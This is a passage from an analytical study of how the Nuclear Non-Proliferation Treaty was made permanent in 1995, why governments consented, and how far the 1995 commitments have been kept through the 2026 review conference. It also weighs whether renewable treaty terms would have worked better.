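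The United States put particular pressure on Mexico and Egypt. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher pointed out that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Craig and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that President Clinton sent both governments "tough messages". The Acronym Institute reports that Egypt and South Africa received diplomatic approaches almost every week, and that other delegations spoke of threats and inducements over trade and aid.

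Mexico and Egypt responded differently to American pressure. Mexico never signed Canada's list, but it sought no co-sponsors for its own draft and did nothing to organise a vote for renewable terms. Its ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, was among the most experienced critics of the nuclear-weapon states. He later said that critics who used to play "in the stadium of the Cold War" now found themselves in Yankee Stadium. Egypt never endorsed permanence, and it obtained a resolution on the Middle East sponsored by the United States. American pressure seems to have worked better on Mexico, which urgently needed money, than on Egypt, which led a bloc of fourteen states and could force a vote.

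South Africa's decision is harder to judge. Some writers have suggested that Thabo Mbeki chose indefinite extension because of his dealings with Clinton and Gore a few weeks before the Pretoria briefing. Du Preez denies this. He says he asked colleagues in the South African foreign ministry, the embassy in Washington and the US State Department, and found no evidence that pressure decided the matter. Craig and colleagues emphasise how badly the new government needed foreign investment. They also quote an unnamed South African delegate, who wondered how a country could avoid seeming to have "caved in" when its own interests led it to the position the United States wanted.

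Du Preez could not have known everything that influenced Mbeki, and by his own account the letters from Washington prompted the briefing. The pressure may therefore have led Mbeki to consider the question without determining his answer. South Africa's later conduct supports du Preez. Its delegation refused Canada's requests to sign the list, although signing would have been easier for a government that was simply obeying Washington. It also opposed a majority vote that the United States was likely to win, and pressed for principles that Washington had not asked for.

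The argument from dominance is weakest in its account of what other governments wanted. Craig and colleagues write that the United States outmanoeuvred "a large majority of the world's states". That is plausible if it refers to states that wanted more disarmament in return for permanence, but it is not true of permanence itself, which about 80 governments had already supported in some form during the general debate. Many of them had joined the treaty to keep their neighbours from acquiring the bomb, and wanted that restraint to last whether or not Washington threatened them.

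### The work of other governments

In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco attributes the result to the connections the United States could draw on. Allies and partners lobbied governments that American diplomats could not easily persuade, helped divide the opposition and won over some opponents. The records of the Canadian campaign, which Rauf and Johnson describe in detail, fit this explanation well.

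After the last preparatory meeting, Canada drew up a list of 74 governments to approach in March and April. It classed 27 as leaning towards indefinite extension, 19 as leaning against and 28 as undecided. Canadian diplomats visited foreign ministries, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations invited delegates to lunch one at a time. They could argue for indefinite extension as representatives of a country that had given up the nuclear option. Westdal told Welsh that they had looked for the leading critics in the Non-Aligned Movement and for members open to persuasion, then tried "to undermine and isolate the critics".

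Other governments supplied much of the rest. At a meeting in Geneva on 21 March, Grigory Berdennikov of Russia first suggested finding a way to show support before a vote. Britain provided the one-sentence draft on 6 April. At the conference, Canada chaired a group that met six times to manage the list, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as members. Canada also brought together 16 representatives from different regions, so that the discussion did not follow the old Cold War blocs.

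Craig and colleagues accept that these networks mattered but regard them as a product of American dominance. That is probably right for the former communist states of Eastern Europe, since many of them hoped to join NATO or the European Union. The explanation fits Russia less well, because Moscow had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration since 1965, when it was Washington's rival, and would have campaigned for one in 1995 whatever the balance of power.

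Direct pressure also had limits that a network could avoid. Rauf and Johnson write that repeated approaches by the nuclear-weapon states irritated governments that had already decided for their own reasons to support permanence. Westdal accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure, but he also thought that threats would often have backfired and could not have led the conference to decide without a vote. He had an interest in playing down threats because he helped organise the campaign, and Canada was not a target of them. Still, it is more plausible that a lunch with the Canadian ambassador won over an undecided government than that the White House threatened all 74.

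Alliances could not secure every member's support for indefinite extension. The members of the South Pacific Forum had pledged to support it, but Papua New Guinea, a prominent member, co-sponsored Indonesia's draft. Still, the opposition had no operation comparable to Canada's. Egypt would not back any extension option until there was progress on Israel, Venezuela had its own plan, and Indonesia and Iran did not settle on 25-year periods with the others until Bandung. Rauf and Johnson think the 25-year proposal might have attracted wider support if the movement's leaders had made it months earlier.

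### Persuasion and the price of consent

Dhanapala gave Welsh a different explanation. He said that every delegation wanted the treaty to continue, and that many wanted to make it permanent but were "not prepared to extend the Treaty indefinitely, period", because they also wanted further commitments on disarmament. On his account, the decisions on principles and reviews persuaded governments because they met a real demand, and his own task was to find wording that the minority could accept. Selezneva quotes Graham as calling the extension "a team effort that required numerous contributions".

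The dates on Canada's list give this explanation some support. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland favoured permanence but delayed signing, along with several Non-Aligned states. According to Rauf and Johnson, they feared that an early majority would allow Canada's draft to pass before the conference had agreed on anything to go with it. Only a few governments signed on 1 and 2 May. By du Preez's account, Dhanapala's group settled the principles on 3 May. From that day until the deadline, 10 to 13 governments signed each day.

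Other causes may have contributed to the rush. Governments released by the failure at Bandung needed a few days to send new instructions, and the approaching deadline would also have pushed governments to decide. But the governments that held back on purpose are important evidence of leverage. They withheld the 90th signature until the text they wanted was nearly finished, without ever threatening to bring down the treaty. Because they supported permanence anyway, they could wait without endangering their own security.

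Opponents of permanence had another source of leverage because its supporters wanted more than a bare majority. The treaty relied on governments accepting its authority, and Dhanapala was determined to avoid a vote. After 4 May a dissenting minority could not stop the extension, but any single government could have forced a vote by objecting on 11 May. Rauf and Johnson estimate that perhaps a third of the parties accepted indefinite extension without a vote because of the decisions on principles and reviews. They describe the Middle East resolution as the least the Arab states would accept in return for not objecting.

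Some of this consent was reluctant. The United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995), a record of statements made after the decision, includes Tanzania's remark that it had joined the compromise with "understandable reluctance", and a formal reservation by Lebanon for as long as Israel stayed outside the treaty. Iran's delegate said that the nuclear-weapon states and their allies had sought support "by any means possible" but had still failed to convince many important governments. These governments did not consider the package a fair exchange, but they let it pass because they had lost the contest for a majority and preferred an imperfect list of promises to an open defeat.

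Persuasion therefore explains the absence of a vote better than it explains the majority. Most of the majority came from governments that saw a permanent treaty as good for their own security, and Canada and its partners got them to sign in support of it. American power mattered most in limiting what the nuclear-weapon states had to concede. It discouraged governments such as Mexico's from leading a blocking coalition, and without one the nuclear-weapon states could reject disarmament deadlines with little fear of losing the extension.

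A united movement with an agreed proposal might have changed this in 1994, when the supporters of permanence were still well short of 90 votes. It could probably have obtained firmer commitments, and perhaps renewable terms. It would have struggled to win a full disarmament timetable, because its members wanted the treaty to survive and the nuclear-weapon states knew it. By May 1995 the remaining opponents could do no more than object openly, and they agreed not to in return for the principles, the reviews and the Middle East resolution. Nugroho Wisnumurti, Indonesia's ambassador, told Welsh that if the nuclear-weapon states did not carry out those commitments, it would be "a betrayal" of the governments that had given up renewable terms to accept them.

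## Whether the promises of 1995 were kept

The loose wording of Decision 2 makes it hard to judge whether the nuclear-weapon states have kept their promises, and therefore whether Nugroho Wisnumurti's warning of "a betrayal" has come true.

| Commitment in 1995 | Position at the end of 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 | Complete in 1996, still not in force | On time, but without full effect |
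| Show "utmost restraint" in testing until then | China and France tested until 1996; none of the five has announced a test since | Late |
| Start talks at once on a ban on producing bomb material | No negotiations | No |
| Reduce nuclear weapons globally | The two largest arsenals have fallen from about 40,000 warheads to about 10,000, but China's is growing | For most of the period |
| Consider further security assurances | No general binding agreement | Discussed only |
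| Improve the detection of undeclared nuclear work | More than 140 states accept wider inspections | Largely |
| Supply only states under full-scope safeguards | Exporters exempted India in 2008 | With one large exception |
| Create more nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000 | New treaties for Southeast Asia and Africa, none for the Middle East | Partly |
| Bring every state into the treaty | 191 parties, up from 178; India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside | Nearly |

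### The test ban and the ban on bomb material

China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May 1995, four days after the extension, and France resumed testing that September. Neither had clearly broken its word, since a promise of "utmost restraint" did not rule out all testing. Both stopped in 1996. India blocked the test-ban text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The negotiators met their deadline only because the text's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September 1996.

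The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 specified states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) lists the nine states as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The three nuclear-weapon states on the list, China, Russia and the United States, share the blame for the delay. But even if all three ratified, the ban could not enter into force without the other six. Of those, India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT and promised nothing in 1995.

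*Experts Assess NPT Review Conference* (Meyer, Jáquez and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can use the ban's provisions for on-site inspection until it is in force. Inspectors therefore cannot investigate the US accusation, which China denies, that China carried out a small test in 2020. The monitoring network already works, however, and Rauf thinks the ban has had an enormous effect even without being in force, because NPT members have stopped testing. That restraint is less secure now that the United States has threatened to resume testing (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

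The parties have made much less progress on banning the production of bomb material. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* traces the deadlock to a handful of states that have refused since the mid-1990s to let negotiations begin in the Conference on Disarmament. Pakistan, which wants any ban to cover existing stocks as well, has been the main objector for much of that time. The nuclear-weapon states are therefore only partly responsible for this failure. All of them except China have declared that they no longer produce material for weapons. But Rauf reports that the United States plans to make highly enriched uranium again by 2030 and that China restarted plutonium separation in 2026. Such material can have other uses, but producing more of it would make a future ban harder to verify.

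### Arsenals before and after the extension

In 1995 Malaysia put the two largest arsenals at 40,000 warheads. Rauf puts them at roughly 10,000 now, or about 90 per cent of the world's total. The two counts may treat retired warheads differently, but that could not explain a drop of about three quarters.

It is harder to show that the 1995 promise caused the fall. Meyer and colleagues' collection puts the two superpowers' arsenals at roughly 63,600 warheads in 1985. On these figures, the arsenals shrank by 23,600 warheads in the last ten years of the fixed term and by about 30,000 in the 31 years since, or about 4.5 per cent a year in both periods. These averages are crude, and most of the cuts since 1995 came early in that period, but they show no obvious change in the rate of reduction when the parties removed the end date.

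For years, the United States and Russia could plausibly say they were making the "systematic and progressive efforts" set out in Decision 2, but that has been harder to say since New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. China is building new missile silo fields, Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile, and France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme. All five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their weapons.

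### Assurances and safeguards

The parties had promised only to consider further steps on security assurances, and they have done little more than that. All five nuclear-weapon states have given binding assurances to Latin America, and some of them to other regions, by ratifying protocols to the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. Non-nuclear states outside these zones still rely on political declarations. In 2026 an early draft recognised the non-nuclear states' "right" to binding assurances, but Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, notes that by the end the draft acknowledged only their "interest" in obtaining them.

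Governments made more progress on safeguards, where most of the new duties fell on the non-nuclear states. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought it into force. The suppliers were less consistent. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes the main exporters, exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons ten years earlier. India thus gained access to nuclear exports that Decision 2 had reserved for states under those safeguards.

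The last paragraph of Decision 2 expresses serious concern about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the Iranian sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which were under IAEA safeguards, and further strikes followed in early 2026. Rauf writes that the agency lost track of nuclear material in Iran as a result. Iran's compliance is also disputed, since the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. At the 2026 conference many Western governments raised the breach but did not condemn the attacks. Iran condemned them and rejected criticism of its programme.

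### Review conferences from 2000 to 2022

Supporters of "permanence with accountability" had expected regular reviews to create consequences for broken promises. The first review conference after the extension seemed to confirm this. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). One was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, which was stronger than anything in Decision 2. The nuclear-weapon states made this promise five years after securing a permanent treaty, so the non-nuclear states still had some influence after the fixed term ended.

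Some of the steps were also specific, such as concluding a treaty on bomb material within five years and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and the five years passed without any negotiations on bomb material. Delegates to the 2005 conference spent more than half of its four weeks on procedure, largely because the Bush administration would not accept the commitments of 2000 as a standard for the review, and they did not agree on a substantive document.

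The parties reached agreement again in 2010, when they adopted a 64-point action plan, reaffirmed the undertaking of 2000 and expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, remembers delegates breaking into applause. No review conference has adopted a substantive document since. The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

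Two of the four review conferences before 1995 reached agreement, compared with two of the six since. There have been too few conferences to prove a decline. If Russia had accepted the text in 2022, half the conferences in each period would have reached agreement.

Gustavo Zlauvinen, the Argentine diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, argues that failing to adopt a document is not the same as failing to review the treaty. Article VIII.3 requires only a review, but Decision 1 also called for recommendations on what to do next. The last preparatory session before the 2026 conference ended without recommendations or a decision on improving the process (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*, 2026). The meetings have taken place much as Decision 1 prescribed, but they have rarely produced the results it called for.

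### What disappeared from the 2026 drafts

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its agenda still required the parties to take the 1995 decisions and resolution into account (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a 13-page draft early in the second week and had cut it to eight pages by the last day. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists much of what he removed, and Meyer, Rauf and Elbahtimy describe other changes.

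| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the 1995 extension | It does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | Removed |
| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | States should adopt the policy | Removed |
| New START | Washington and Moscow should keep to its limits | Removed |
| Bomb material | Moratoriums on production | Removed |
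| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Interactive discussion in open session in every review cycle | Private session in the next cycle only |
| Nuclear testing | Support for the test ban and for a norm against testing | Support for the test ban and moratoriums only |

The statement on indefinite possession bore most directly on the bargain of 1995. It began as an operative paragraph, but by 17 May Viet had moved it to the preamble and reworded it to say that the extension "does not constitute" an endorsement of indefinite possession. Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, wanted to restore the words "does not imply". It feared the new wording might suggest that some governments did read the extension as an endorsement, according to a United Nations transcript (2026) of the 18 May debate.

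Russia asked Viet to delete the paragraph. Its delegate argued that the treaty had rested since 1968 on the idea that nuclear weapons must eventually be eliminated, so the statement was redundant, and he warned against reinterpreting the 1995 decision. Canada replied that the parties had since made the treaty permanent, and that some governments now claimed Article VI required only negotiations, not disarmament itself. Britain and South Africa accepted the paragraph unchanged. Iran wanted to go further and reject any assumption that anyone had ever held nuclear weapons legally.

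The paragraph was missing from the next draft. If it was as redundant as Russia maintained, Russia would have lost nothing by keeping it. Still, its removal does not show that the nuclear-weapon states now claim a permanent right to their weapons. Russia was the only state to ask for the deletion that morning, arguing that no such right existed. Viet was also shortening the whole text, from 19 preambular paragraphs to seven and from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). The non-nuclear states lost a plain sentence, agreed by all five nuclear-weapon states, that they could have quoted at later reviews.

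Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific action. The American delegate said that the United States "cannot embrace" all past commitments because some were obsolete, and gave New START as an example. In its closing statement, which Rauf quotes, the United States added that the NPT "is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The majority won one of these disputes and kept language supporting the test ban, despite an American attempt to remove it.

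The final obstacle was the sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so no government had to block it in public. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to taking one part of the package alone, so the conference also lost the plan for discussing the nuclear-weapon states' reports. Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, a nonproliferation specialist in Vienna, considers this one of the biggest losses because even the weakened plan would have added something new to the reviews.

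Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the draft by the end. Their indifference is understandable, because the nuclear-weapon states had removed most of what the others wanted. Adopting the draft would mainly have recorded how much less those states were now willing to promise.

### Two preparatory sessions or three

On 21 May, speaking for 31 mostly European states, the Netherlands proposed holding the next review conference in 2030, with two preparatory sessions in 2028 and 2029 instead of the usual three. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the sponsors wanted to return to the original cycle after the pandemic had delayed the 2020 conference by two years. They also wanted to leave 2027 free for preparation and to link the preparatory work more closely to the conference by holding the second session later.

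Rauf, who helped draft the strengthened review process in 1995, calls the plan an "underhand ploy" to amend Decision 1 without admitting it. He suspects that its sponsors wanted to relieve pressure on NATO members and other states that rely on American nuclear protection. The proposal only partly supports this reading. It would have removed a third of the preparatory meetings but kept their mandate to make recommendations. It would also have brought the next review conference forward by a year, which would have done little to help a government escape scrutiny.

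The plan failed for lack of consensus. The parties instead agreed to hold a conference in New York in 2031, with sessions in 2028, 2029 and 2030, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Canada, which had championed frequent reviews in 1995, was one of the plan's sponsors, so even some of the original advocates now seem to doubt that a third session is worth holding.

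### The Middle East resolution after 1995

Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates joined the treaty within two years of the Middle East resolution, so Rauf's claim that none of its requirements has been met is slightly too harsh. But Israel, the state that mattered most to the Arab governments, has neither joined nor accepted full-scope safeguards. Rauf cites an estimate of 80 to 90 Israeli warheads. The region still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

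For 15 years the parties had no procedure for carrying out the resolution. In 2010 they agreed that the UN Secretary-General and the three depositaries would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, with all the region's states attending. Finland offered to host it, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, tried to arrange the terms. Israel, which had not taken part in the 2010 decision, wanted to discuss regional security more broadly, while the Arab states wanted to concentrate on the zone. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place that year. Egypt walked out of a preparatory session the following April in protest. Israeli and Arab officials later met informally in Switzerland, but the promised conference never took place.

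At the 2015 review the Arab states sought a firm date for the conference, and the last draft would have required the Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016, whether or not the states of the region had agreed on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and the review ended without a document. The United States and Britain were two of the three depositaries that had sponsored the 1995 resolution, which the plan was meant to carry out. Their objection that a conference imposed on Israel would achieve nothing has some force. But it also effectively gave Israel, which had promised nothing, a veto over a commitment the depositaries had made to other states.

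The Arab states then took the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority could act, as supporters of the test ban had done in 1996. Under a decision of December 2018, the Secretary-General convenes a conference on the zone every year until the participants conclude a treaty. The conference first met in 2019 and had held six sessions by the end of 2025, but Israel has declined to attend. The participants can develop rules and draft text among themselves, but a zone without Israel would leave out the only state in the region thought to have nuclear weapons.

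Early drafts of the 2026 document reaffirmed the 1995 resolution and endorsed the UN conference. Rauf reports that by the final version the reference to Israel's obligations had almost vanished and the depositaries' responsibilities had become vague. The Arab states complained that the text met none of their main demands. The failure to carry out the resolution, more plainly than that of any other 1995 promise, leaves a party worse off than it expected, because the Arab governments had given up their objection to permanence in return for it.

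### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Many non-nuclear states eventually stopped waiting for the nuclear-weapon states to agree. They started from the concern about humanitarian consequences expressed in the 2010 document. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, the climate and food supplies. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban, and 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017.

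The choice of forum mattered as much as the subject, because NPT reviews need consensus and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a text, while the negotiators of the prohibition treaty could decide by majority. They banned the manufacture, possession, use and stationing of nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that joins must accept a binding plan to destroy its arsenal by a deadline, a commitment the non-nuclear states had failed to obtain in Article VI and again in Decision 2. The prohibition treaty entered into force in 2021 and has 99 parties.

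Disappointment with the NPT reviews was only one cause of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, since the humanitarian conferences that led to it began after the successful 2010 review and before the 2015 review failed. But that failure made it harder to argue that the NPT process deserved more time. The negotiators gave the new treaty unlimited duration too, so the governments most dissatisfied with the permanent NPT had evidently not concluded that a prohibition should have an end date. An end date would have given them no leverage anyway, because the states they wanted to influence were not going to join.

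No state has given up a warhead because of the treaty. So far it has influenced what governments argue about, and the nuclear-weapon states take that influence seriously enough to resist it. In 2026 France told the conference that it could not accept even a factual reference to the treaty's existence, but the final draft still contained one.

### How much permanence explains

Paul Meyer, whose country led the 1995 campaign to make the treaty permanent, now thinks that many non-nuclear states "may well feel buyers' remorse", because permanence has given them "scant leverage over the conduct of the nuclear-weapon states". He cites the delay to the test ban, which was those non-nuclear states' first priority in 1995.

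The record before 1995 is evidence against blaming permanence for the slow pace of disarmament. The two largest arsenals first grew and then shrank under the same duration clause, while relations between Washington and Moscow changed completely. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to secure consensus at the 1985 review conference, even though arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. The treaty's end date cannot explain that success, because the treaty had the same end date in 1980, when the review conference failed.

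Renewable terms would not have put pressure on governments at the right moments either. Under Indonesia's 25-year proposal, the first renewal would have come in 2020. The talks on bomb material had already stalled when the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A renewal decision some 20 years away would probably not have changed any of this. The shorter terms in du Preez's memorandum would have brought a vote in 2010, the last year in which the parties agreed on anything substantial.

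Several experts blame great-power politics for the more recent failures. Adam Scheinman, who represented the United States on nonproliferation under Presidents Obama and Biden, calls the 2026 outcome a failure of the treaty's political process, not of the treaty. Mukhatzhanova attributes it to competition among China, Russia and the United States and to the growing importance of nuclear weapons in their policies. Goodman observes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional dispute. These disputes had little to do with how long the NPT lasts, and an end date for the treaty would not have settled the wars in Ukraine or Iran.

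A regional dispute explains why a conference failed to adopt its draft, but not why the draft had become so weak. In 2026 the nuclear-weapon states cut the disarmament text together, though they disagreed about almost everything else, and they faced no visible consequences. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them that it was wrong to assume others would uphold nonproliferation if they neglected disarmament. María Antonieta Jáquez, who coordinates Mexico's disarmament policy, expects the non-nuclear states to keep complying regardless. If the nuclear-weapon states agree with her, Nakamitsu's warning gives them little reason to change course.

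Meyer's complaint is justified here. Thailand pointed out in 2026 that the parties to the prohibition treaty made up a majority of the NPT states at the conference. The opponents of permanence never managed to organise a bloc that large in 1995. With 191 parties, an extension would now need 96 votes, and the members of the prohibition treaty could come close to blocking it on their own. Many of them, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, value the NPT too highly to want it to end, so they might well have voted to renew it. But because the NPT is now permanent, the nuclear-weapon states did not have to ask for those votes in 2026.

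## Whether a treaty with an expiry date would have lasted

If the parties had chosen Indonesia's 25-year terms in 1995, the treaty would have come up for renewal in 2020. The 15-year terms in du Preez's memorandum would have brought decisions in 2010 and 2025. In practice, the parties would have faced the 2020 decision at the review conference that the pandemic delayed until 2022. Looking back in 2026, du Preez thinks renewal then "may have been impossible", given how that conference went and how far international security had deteriorated.

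### Renewal in 2010, 2022 or 2025

This is probably too pessimistic. The 2022 conference failed because its final document needed consensus and Russia objected. Under Article X.2, renewal would have needed only a majority of the parties, 96 out of 191, so no single government could have stopped it. The prohibition treaty had 66 members in August 2022, and even if all of them had withheld their votes, they would have been 30 short of blocking renewal.

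Du Preez would be right if renewal had needed consensus. The majority rule in Article X.2 covers only the 1995 extension conference, so the parties would have had to agree there on how to make later decisions. South Africa's lawyers assumed that a majority would decide at a review conference. But review conferences customarily work by consensus, and a government that wanted something in return for renewal would have had good reason to insist on that custom. The parties could also have disagreed over the length of the next term. If they had fixed a series of 25-year terms in advance, they would have faced a yes-or-no question in 2022. If they had left the length open, supporters of permanence, of 25 years and of five years might each have fallen short of 96 votes.

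A second 25-year term would have ended in spring 2020, just as the pandemic led governments to postpone the review conference, which did not meet until August 2022. A short gap might not have mattered, since the treaty's first 25 years ended on 5 March 1995 and the parties extended it nine weeks later, apparently without any government treating it as having lapsed in between. A gap of more than two years would have been harder to ignore. Governments could have met briefly just to vote, but every absence would have counted against renewal. Under automatic renewal, a new term would have begun whether or not anyone met.

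With 15-year terms, the first renewal vote would have coincided with the successful review of 2010 and would probably have passed easily. The second would have come at a much worse time. After its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and by March 2026 it was openly reviewing whether to leave the NPT, according to a former EU ambassador to the IAEA in an analysis published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The former ambassador warns that other states may conclude that membership brings obligations without protection. Some of them might have stayed away from a renewal vote. Still, Iran's neighbours would have had a strong reason to keep Iran bound by the treaty, and a dispute over one country would probably not have prevented a majority for renewal.

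The greater risk was that states would prepare for the treaty's end in the years before each vote, as Einhorn warned. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London research group BASIC, names South Korea and Saudi Arabia as potential "hedging" states even though the NPT is now permanent.

The consequences of a failed renewal would have been severe. Pilat (2020), in *A World Without the NPT Redux*, expects that governments would at first praise nonproliferation more loudly than before, then gradually put other interests ahead of it. If the NPT's safeguards agreements lapsed, older arrangements might cover some imported material and equipment, but large amounts of nuclear material would not be covered. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires its members to keep their safeguards agreements, but the states that oppose it account for most of the nuclear activity under inspection. Pilat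 advised the American delegation in 1995 and wrote the paper as a warning, so he had no reason to play down the danger. If governments had shared his view, they would have been more likely to renew the treaty, and threats to let it lapse would have been less convincing.

### Why governments choose limited terms

Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, argues that an end date need not be a sign of weak commitment. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, builds a mathematical model of two states that know how much an agreement will produce in total but not how the gains will divide in practice. Call the total gain *g* and the first state's expected share *m*. In each period the agreement and chance together give the two states:

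*Y*₁ = *m* + *e* + *u*₁

*Y*₂ = *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂

The term *e* is a surprise in how the gains divide, and it stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. The terms *u*₁ and *u*₂ are good or bad luck unrelated to the agreement, and they change every period.

In Koremenos's simulations, the agreement produces 8 units and each state expects to get 4. If *e*, the surprise in how the gains are divided, turns out to be 2, the first state gets 6 in every period and the second gets 2, apart from chance variation. A permanent agreement would keep that division. If the agreement ends after one period, the states can renegotiate and return to roughly 4 each, though they lose something by renegotiating. Neither state knows beforehand which of them the surprise will favor, and both dislike risk, so both may prefer the shorter agreement. A limited term becomes more valuable as the possible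 surprise gets larger.

Luck has the opposite effect. Suppose that *e* is 2 but bad luck reduces the first state's gain by 2 in the first period. The state receives 4, as it expected, and cannot tell that the agreement favours it. When luck plays a large part, the states learn little from one period and gain less from renegotiating. They should wait longer before renegotiating, or make the agreement permanent from the start.

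Koremenos finds the same kind of uncertainty in the NPT negotiations. In the 1960s the non-nuclear states did not know which countries would join, what inspections would cost their industries, or how hard the nuclear-weapon states would work at disarmament. They could lose heavily if they gave up the bomb and others kept it or acquired it. She sees virtually no chance of a comparable loss for the nuclear-weapon states and thinks this is why they preferred a treaty without an end date. That view understates the Soviet fear of a West German bomb. Because separating the treaty's effects from everything else would take many years, a long trial period followed by permanence made sense.

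In the model, a limited term is valuable because the parties can correct the division of gains when it ends. The NPT fits the model less well in this respect, because the 1995 conference could decide only how long the treaty would last, and the parties had to put their new commitments into a separate political text.

Disarmament also differs from the surprise in the model because it depends on what the nuclear-weapon states keep choosing to do. Koremenos recognises this in a footnote, suggesting that a broader model could let the non-nuclear states make extension depend on the disarmament they observe. Where uncertainty persists, she expects a series of limited agreements, although renegotiating may be too burdensome with many parties. Her theory therefore supports permanence in 1995 on questions that experience had settled, such as the effect on civilian industry, but gives some support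 to renewable terms on disarmament.

### How common end dates are

Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register them. The working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) explains the method. At least two trained coders recorded each agreement's provisions, and a separate group judged what problems the governments had been trying to solve. This kept the judgement about uncertainty separate from the record of the treaty's length. When the paper was written, the sample held 145 agreements. Uncertainty about future conditions was a significant problem in 68 per cent of the 25 security agreements.

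The sample has since grown to 234 agreements, concluded between 1925 and 2004, and *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that most have an end date. In her book *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Onderco cites her finding that about half of security treaties have limited terms, which average five years. That average may rest on only a dozen or so treaties, but it makes the NPT's 25-year first term look unusually long. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that governments used end dates more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when limited terms were burdensome.

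She counts an extended agreement once but counts each new agreement in a renegotiated series separately, which affects these figures. Coffee-trading countries, for example, concluded an agreement in 1962 and renegotiated its export quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, so that series could enter the sample several times, while the NPT could enter only once. The figures therefore show that governments often write end dates into agreements, but not that most of their cooperation is temporary.

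Koremenos similarly criticizes studies that record every expired agreement as a failure. She argues that success depends on whether the cooperation lasts, and the coffee agreements kept countries cooperating for about 25 years, until they no longer needed the agreements. The comparison with the NPT is limited because governments will always need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

An end date may also make an agreement easier to reach. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Some of that difference may exist because those agreements dealt with harder subjects, but the NPT's history is consistent with the finding. Italy and others accepted the treaty only after the co-chairmen had given up unlimited duration. Renewable terms would have spread the bargaining over several conferences.

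### New START

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons through a series of agreements with end dates. START I expired in December 2009 after 15 years, and New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, replaced it 14 months later. New START ran for ten years from 5 February 2011, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more.

In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use New START's approaching expiry to get Russia to accept limits on all its warheads and to bring China into arms control. Russia offered to freeze warhead numbers for a year, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify it. President Biden then agreed to a full five-year extension without conditions, which took effect two days before the treaty would have expired. The United States also wanted the treaty's existing limits, so its threat to let them lapse was hard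 to sustain, as the non-nuclear states' threat had been in 1995.

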